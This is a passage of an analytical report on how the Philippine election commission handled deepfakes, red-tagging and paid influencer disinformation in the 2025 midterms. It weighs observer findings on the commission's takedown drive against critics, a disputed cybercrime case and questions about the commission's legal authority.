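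Garcia then said COMELEC had to identify the people responsible before it could bring a criminal case, and asked, "who will we run after?" (Aning and Subingsubing, 2025, *Comelec probing Makabayan bloc's red-tagging complaints*). The complainants blamed military units and the government's anti-insurgency task force, but Garcia said it would be difficult to send a whole organization to prison.

He was right about prosecution, but a takedown request did not require a suspect, and Castro had already supplied much of what such a request needed. COMELEC could have asked Meta to remove the video while investigators looked for its maker. There is no known record that it did, or that either the video or the fake "Makabayan" page came down.

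Castro took the matter to the NBI on 27 March. She added a complaint about a YouTube video claiming she had died of a heart attack after learning of Sara Duterte's impeachment. *NBI urged to probe 'red-tagging' of Makabayan bets* (Argosino, 2025) reports that the video no longer appeared in searches and that Castro thought someone might have taken it down. Nothing connects its disappearance to COMELEC. Castro described edited photos and a misleading thumbnail, so the video was probably a cheapfake. In her letter to the NBI, she also asked investigators to respect due process and free speech.

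Castro had a personal reason for that caution. In February, Meta suspended her official Facebook page for 180 days for "impersonation", according to *Castro's group cries 'repression' as Meta suspends her FB page* (2025). The company unpublished a second page on 15 March, four days after she asked COMELEC for help with the fake one. Andrade (2025) reported in *Party list group eyes raps vs Meta for censorship* that Castro appealed without success and considered suing. She called the decisions censorship, but they could also have been moderation errors, and there is no evidence that COMELEC requested them.

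The red-tagging continued through election day, when a Facebook page used a genuine photo of Castro outside her polling place to suggest that she was recruiting at a school. Tsek.ph's *Castro red-tagged after casting vote* (2025) identified the original photo. In 2026, DFRLab found a network that used AI-generated images in a campaign against Filipino activists and described Kabataan and another Makabayan party-list, Gabriela, as communist fronts. Its researchers linked the network with moderate confidence to an army battalion or people affiliated with it, but could not rule out a private contractor. Their finding does not identify who made the 2025 videos, but it supports Garcia's point that such operators are hard to name.

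### Deepfakes about COMELEC

The Inquirer reported on 7 May, in *Meta takes down 'thousands' of fake accounts, pages*, that COMELEC itself had recently become the subject of deepfake videos. The newspaper did not describe the videos, and there is no known record that anyone asked for their removal or that they were removed. None of the deepfakes that Gonzales and Chua discussed involved the commission.

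In April 2024, before the campaign, deepfake videos used President Marcos's face and voice to make him appear to order the military to act against another country. A Presidential Communications Office official said the videos had been taken down, according to Cervantes (2024) in *PCO exec*. DICT and the National Security Council were investigating the videos three months before COMELEC publicly launched Task Force KKK.

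## Whether the drive worked and whether its powers were justified

The EU Election Observation Mission gave the task force its most favorable outside assessment. It concluded that disinformation had only a limited impact on the online campaign, partly because COMELEC took a tough line and worked with 24 organizations to identify and remove harmful content. People the observers interviewed had expected disinformation to be a dominant issue.

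The mission's analysts assessed the content and tone of 99,642 social media posts between 28 March and 11 May and classed 51,829 of them as election-related. Of the candidates' posts, 73.4 per cent carried the message "vote for me", and almost all were positive or neutral. These figures describe the official campaign well, but candidates' own posts are a poor source for finding deepfakes, because most of the known examples came from pages or individual users with no declared link to a campaign.

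The monitoring also cannot show what the removals achieved. Analysts would have found few false posts whether the platforms had deleted most of them or few had appeared in the first place. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on how far flagged posts had spread before removal, or on what happened to similar posts that nobody flagged. The mission began monitoring more than six weeks into the campaign, so it had no earlier period for comparison.

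It also pointed to the small number of fact-checks. Vera Files and Rappler reviewed 57 election-related posts during the campaign, 46 on national matters and 11 on local ones. But that number depends on fact-checkers' staff and budgets as well as on the amount of disinformation. Sources disagree about whether fact-checking capacity was growing. The mission reported that Meta's partners were making more paid detections, while *Chasing the Wind* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) reported that large technology companies were withdrawing money from fact-checkers.

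The mission described COMELEC as only one of several causes of the "limited impact". Another was an AI model that Meta had introduced to detect violations of its rules. The mission also thought that journalists and politicians often misunderstood what disinformation was, which may be why press reports made the problem look larger than the mission's data did. If so, part of the "limited impact" was unrelated to removals.

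COMELEC's own messages probably reached few people. The mission found that only six of the commission's 276 voter education posts drew a large audience. The rest averaged about 400 reactions on a page with more than 1.5 million followers. If the task force's corrections reached no more people, they would have done little to counter a viral fake.

International IDEA's profile, which Arizona State University hosts, is even more positive. It credits COMELEC's monitoring with a large reduction in harmful narratives and reports that the platforms supplied tools and training that the commission could not have provided alone. According to the profile, election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have also turned to the "Philippine model" for their own AI rules, though their interest shows only that the rules are influential, not that they work.

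The profile draws on interviews with COMELEC staff, which were checked against internal documents and public sources. But its description of what Meta and TikTok did closely matches the EU mission's, so it may not be independent confirmation. The profile is part of a project that International IDEA runs with partners including Microsoft, which sells AI products.

### Networks and paid influencers

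Lanuza and colleagues, who studied the people behind online propaganda, were less impressed. They did fieldwork in Laoag and Cebu City between October 2024 and March 2025, spending time with influencers, campaigners and media workers while following the same people and stories online. They found campaigners using AI while election rules "tried but ultimately struggled to catch up". They did not set out to assess the task force, and their fieldwork ended before the Threat Monitoring Center opened.

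In Laoag, the Marcos family's home ground, local vloggers had formed groups that arranged sponsorships and campaign work. The same person could be a civic volunteer, a lifestyle vlogger and a campaign endorser. Payment was usually informal, in cash, favors or Facebook Stars, a digital gift that viewers send to creators. The researchers searched Meta's public ad library for this spending but learned little, because most sponsored posts ran through personal or entertainment accounts that nobody had registered as political.

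A takedown request is a weak tool against this kind of operation because it covers only a specific post, page or account. If Meta removed one vlogger's post, the sponsor would lose very little, since the vlogger would keep the audience and the sponsor, and other members of the group could repeat the message in different words.

Many posts also contain nothing plainly false. In 2022, Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister, published comic skits mocking Len-Len, a stand-in for her brother's opponent, Leni Robredo. The skits alluded to old false stories without repeating them outright, and Lanuza and colleagues argue that this let the skits evade rules on disinformation.

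The Sigla Research Center reached similar conclusions in a report that the Daily Guardian's *The influencer as journalist* identifies as *Imperfect Allies*. Three Sigla staff members wrote *Chasing the Wind*, so the two studies are not independent. PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drives 2025 midterm election narratives* summarizes the report's account of the "polvoron video", which implied that President Marcos used drugs. Supporters of the Duterte family added AI-generated clips, parody jingles and memes, and the story persisted despite repeated fact-checks.

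The drug story shows how one fake can multiply. A platform that deleted the original would still have to find every later version and decide whether each was deception, commentary or a joke. Sigla's analysts also believed that the campaign had eroded confidence in Marcos, but the summary does not measure that effect. *Rewriting reality* (2025), from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), likewise attributes a fall in trust in Marcos to sustained propaganda. The timing is consistent with that account, but also with other explanations, such as dissatisfaction with the government. The critics have no better proof that disinformation changed opinion than the EU mission has that removals kept it from doing so.

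In the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, journalist Regine Cabato argues against relying on takedowns. She calls the platforms' removals "opaque and selective" and notes that they cluster around elections, while propagandists post all year and present much of their material as entertainment. On TikTok, supporters of the Dutertes shared AI images of monuments that do not exist and of Duterte as a baby. The platforms' bans did not cover these images because they were not fake endorsements. After the vote, copied posts credited Rodrigo Duterte with a free tuition law that Senator-elect Bam Aquino had written.

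People interviewed by the EU mission said troll farms had become more decentralized and no longer relied on identical messages and hashtags, which would make them harder to find. Cabato instead saw a return to crude copying and pasting, and blamed weaker enforcement by Facebook. If Cabato is right, Meta could have caught many of these posts in bulk without waiting for COMELEC to list them one by one.

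Removing a whole network does more than removing a post, because the operators lose their accounts and followers. TikTok removed three such networks in April 2025. But operators can adapt, and when Vera Files published an investigation of influence operations on TikTok, 33 of the accounts it had monitored were still active, six of them under new usernames.

Another gap became apparent in June 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc., had used the chatbot to produce comments that supported Marcos and attacked the Dutertes. According to PCIJ, the comments appeared on Facebook and TikTok. Cabato adds that the users had ChatGPT analyze content and write promotional material, and that OpenAI banned them.

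COMELEC's definition of deepfakes covers only images, video and audio, so it did not include these comments. The commission could still have treated them as the work of "false amplifiers" or as undisclosed AI content, but it would have had to find them first, and a short written comment looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. OpenAI could see how its product was being used, and it closed the accounts to stop them from generating more text instead of removing comments individually.

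Takedowns can still be useful. Cabato wants platforms to keep removing repeat offenders and cites Meta's and YouTube's suspension of SMNI, a media outlet owned by Apollo Quiboloy. In Cebu City, Lanuza and colleagues found that people offline cared about flooding, traffic and food prices, while online groups argued about other things. This gives some support to the EU mission's view that disinformation had limited effects, since voters there may have ignored much of the propaganda whether or not a platform removed it.

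### Persistent red-tagging

Red-tagging is the clearest example of harmful content that COMELEC's rules did not stop. The EU Election Observation Mission recorded cases in its social media monitoring and wrote that the practice had persisted despite the commission's warnings and resolutions. Its observers also noted inflammatory rhetoric and red-tagging in Cebu, Davao, Benguet, La Union, Metro Manila and the Bangsamoro region. The mission gave no total, so the scale is unknown.

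COMELEC was in a difficult position because some of the accused were part of the government. The Makabayan coalition complained that the government's anti-insurgency task force was using the police and others to harass its candidates, and the police later helped staff the Threat Monitoring Center. There is no evidence that the police ignored reports of red-tagging, but the coalition had reason to doubt their neutrality.

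A second group of observers, from the International Coalition for Human Rights in the Philippines (ICHRP), was much harsher about the election as a whole. Its *International Observer Mission on the 2025 Philippine Elections* (2025) concluded that the vote did not meet international standards for free and fair elections, and blamed counterinsurgency strategy, political dynasties and foreign influence, among other factors. The report's reference to "systematic anti-people policies" suggests a strong political viewpoint. Its verdict is not a test of the takedown system, but it shows how much a narrow focus on false posts can leave out.

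### The Isabela case

The task force's first cybercrime complaint of the campaign raised the opposite concern, that COMELEC was using its powers against a critic. The complaint was over the videos about hacking the counting machines, which Jeryll Harold Respicio posted on 24 and 25 January 2025. Respicio, a lawyer and accountant, was running for vice mayor of Reina Mercedes, a town in Isabela. The videos came down on 10 February, according to *Comelec files rap vs vice mayoral aspirant over poll manipulation videos* (2025), which does not identify who removed them.

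COMELEC filed its complaint 18 days later, so it was no longer trying to stop the videos from spreading on that page. The commission also announced that it would seek to have Respicio disqualified, disbarred and stripped of his accountancy license. The reports of the case do not indicate that he had used AI.

Respicio said he had exposed a weakness in the machines. He argued that someone could rig the result if a machine connected to the internet before printing its election returns, the paper record of the count. Garcia answered that officials printed and posted the returns first and connected the transmission device afterward, so everyone would know the true count before anyone could tamper with it. GMA News' *Comelec files cybercrime complaint vs Isabela vice mayoral bet* reports that Respicio had also claimed the machines contained "backdoor" programs, a more serious allegation that Garcia's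 explanation did not address.

Respicio won the election with 6,042 votes to his half-brother's 5,456 (Visaya, 2025, *Comelec suspends proclamation of Isabela lawyer who ‘can hack system’*). COMELEC's First Division had already suspended his proclamation, which kept him from taking office, in an order dated 12 May, election day. It cited the disqualification case that COMELEC itself had filed against him. He was one of 19 candidates whose proclamations were suspended, according to GMA News. The division lifted the suspension on 2 June while the legal proceedings continued (Daily Tribune, 2025, *Comelec lifts suspension on Isabela vice mayor-elect’s proclamation*).

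GMA News' *Isabela vice mayor-elect surrenders to court amid arrest warrant for cybercrime complaint* reports that he also faced arrest and surrendered at a Manila court. He planned to post bail of 32,000 pesos on each of two counts, one for each video. He denied that the videos were false and said COMELEC had since adopted his proposal to forbid an internet connection before the returns were printed. There is no known verdict.

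The EU mission called this case "particularly concerning" and accused COMELEC of responding to concerns about the election "either dismissively, or punitively". The mission described the charge as cyber libel, but its footnote cites Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code together with the Cybercrime Prevention Act. *Comelec sues local bet who claimed ACMs hackable* cites the same article, whose title refers to unlawful publication and "unlawful utterances". The offense is therefore not libel, which concerns damage to reputation. The mission's objection still applies, because the possible penalty for speech about voting machines was prison.

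Garcia defended the complaint on the day COMELEC filed it. He told the Inquirer that the commission had the right and the power to protect the integrity of the elections and was not being "onion-skinned", or too sensitive to criticism. He said elsewhere that the videos were dangerous because they conditioned the public to believe that someone could rig the result. Garcia argued that Respicio could claim credit for the manipulation if he won and blame others for it if he lost.

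That is a reasonable concern, since false claims of rigging can damage trust in a sound election. But COMELEC had a stake in the dispute because it ran the machines. It complained about Respicio, who had criticized them, and then suspended his victory in a case it had brought and would decide. The EU mission found wide public trust in the machines, but it also heard complaints that experts had little chance to review the source code in detail. A public demonstration and a detailed rebuttal would have answered Respicio without discouraging others from reporting real faults.

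### Rules without a statute

Critics also questioned whether COMELEC had the power to make such rules. COMELEC relied on the Constitution, the Omnibus Election Code, the Fair Elections Act and related laws in the preamble to its *Resolution No. 11064* (2024). The EU mission thought some of COMELEC's resolutions went beyond adding detail to existing law, and included digital campaigning and AI among the subjects on which the commission had made substantive changes. It said such overreach "arguably amounts to de facto law-making" and warned that rules of this kind could fail if challenged in court.

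The mission's strongest legal criticism was of two other resolutions, which made sexist and discriminatory remarks election offenses. It argued that only Congress could extend criminal liability in this way. The objection is weaker against Resolution 11064, which relies on an existing offense, but it still applies because the resolution reaches beyond that offense.

COMELEC had practical reasons to act. In May 2024, four months before the commission issued its own rules, PCIJ (2024) reported that Garcia had urged Congress to pass a law on candidates' social media content. He wanted to put candidates on a more equal footing, since the Fair Elections Act already limited their television and radio time. Most of those the EU mission consulted welcomed the new resolutions.

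The registration rule is harder to defend as a measure against deception. Registration helps officials learn who is campaigning and how much they spend. But if a platform removes a page over missing paperwork, voters lose everything on it, including accurate statements about the candidate. A fine or a correction deadline would have pressured the candidate with less harm to voters. There is no known count of pages that platforms removed for this reason.

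### Calls for stronger powers

Garcia complained that COMELEC had too little power because the platforms could refuse its requests. Before the campaign, he also told reporters that the commission might not have enough staff to monitor social media and AI use and might need help from citizens' groups and IT experts, according to BusinessWorld.

A statute could specify who may order a removal and on what grounds, and give the person who posted the content a right to appeal. But it could also worsen the problem in the Isabela case. Lanuza and colleagues warn of "legislative opportunism", in which politicians use public alarm about disinformation to gain control over online speech. They cite fake news laws that Southeast Asian governments have used against critics, and describe recent Philippine congressional hearings as a "witch hunt" by Marcos's allies against pro-Duterte influencers. Cabato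 prefers rules on campaign finance, platform transparency and data privacy to vaguely worded censorship laws.

Those alternatives would address the paid networks more directly than a power to order deletions. If influencers had to disclose who paid them, investigators could trace payments across posts. Researchers would also need better access to platform data, which became harder to obtain after Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread.

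COMELEC wrote Resolution 11064 for the 2025 national and local elections and the separate Bangsamoro parliamentary elections, so it would apparently need a new or extended resolution to apply the same rules to later elections. The task force was still active in 2026, when COMELEC invoked the Omnibus Election Code against false posts about a postponement of the village elections.
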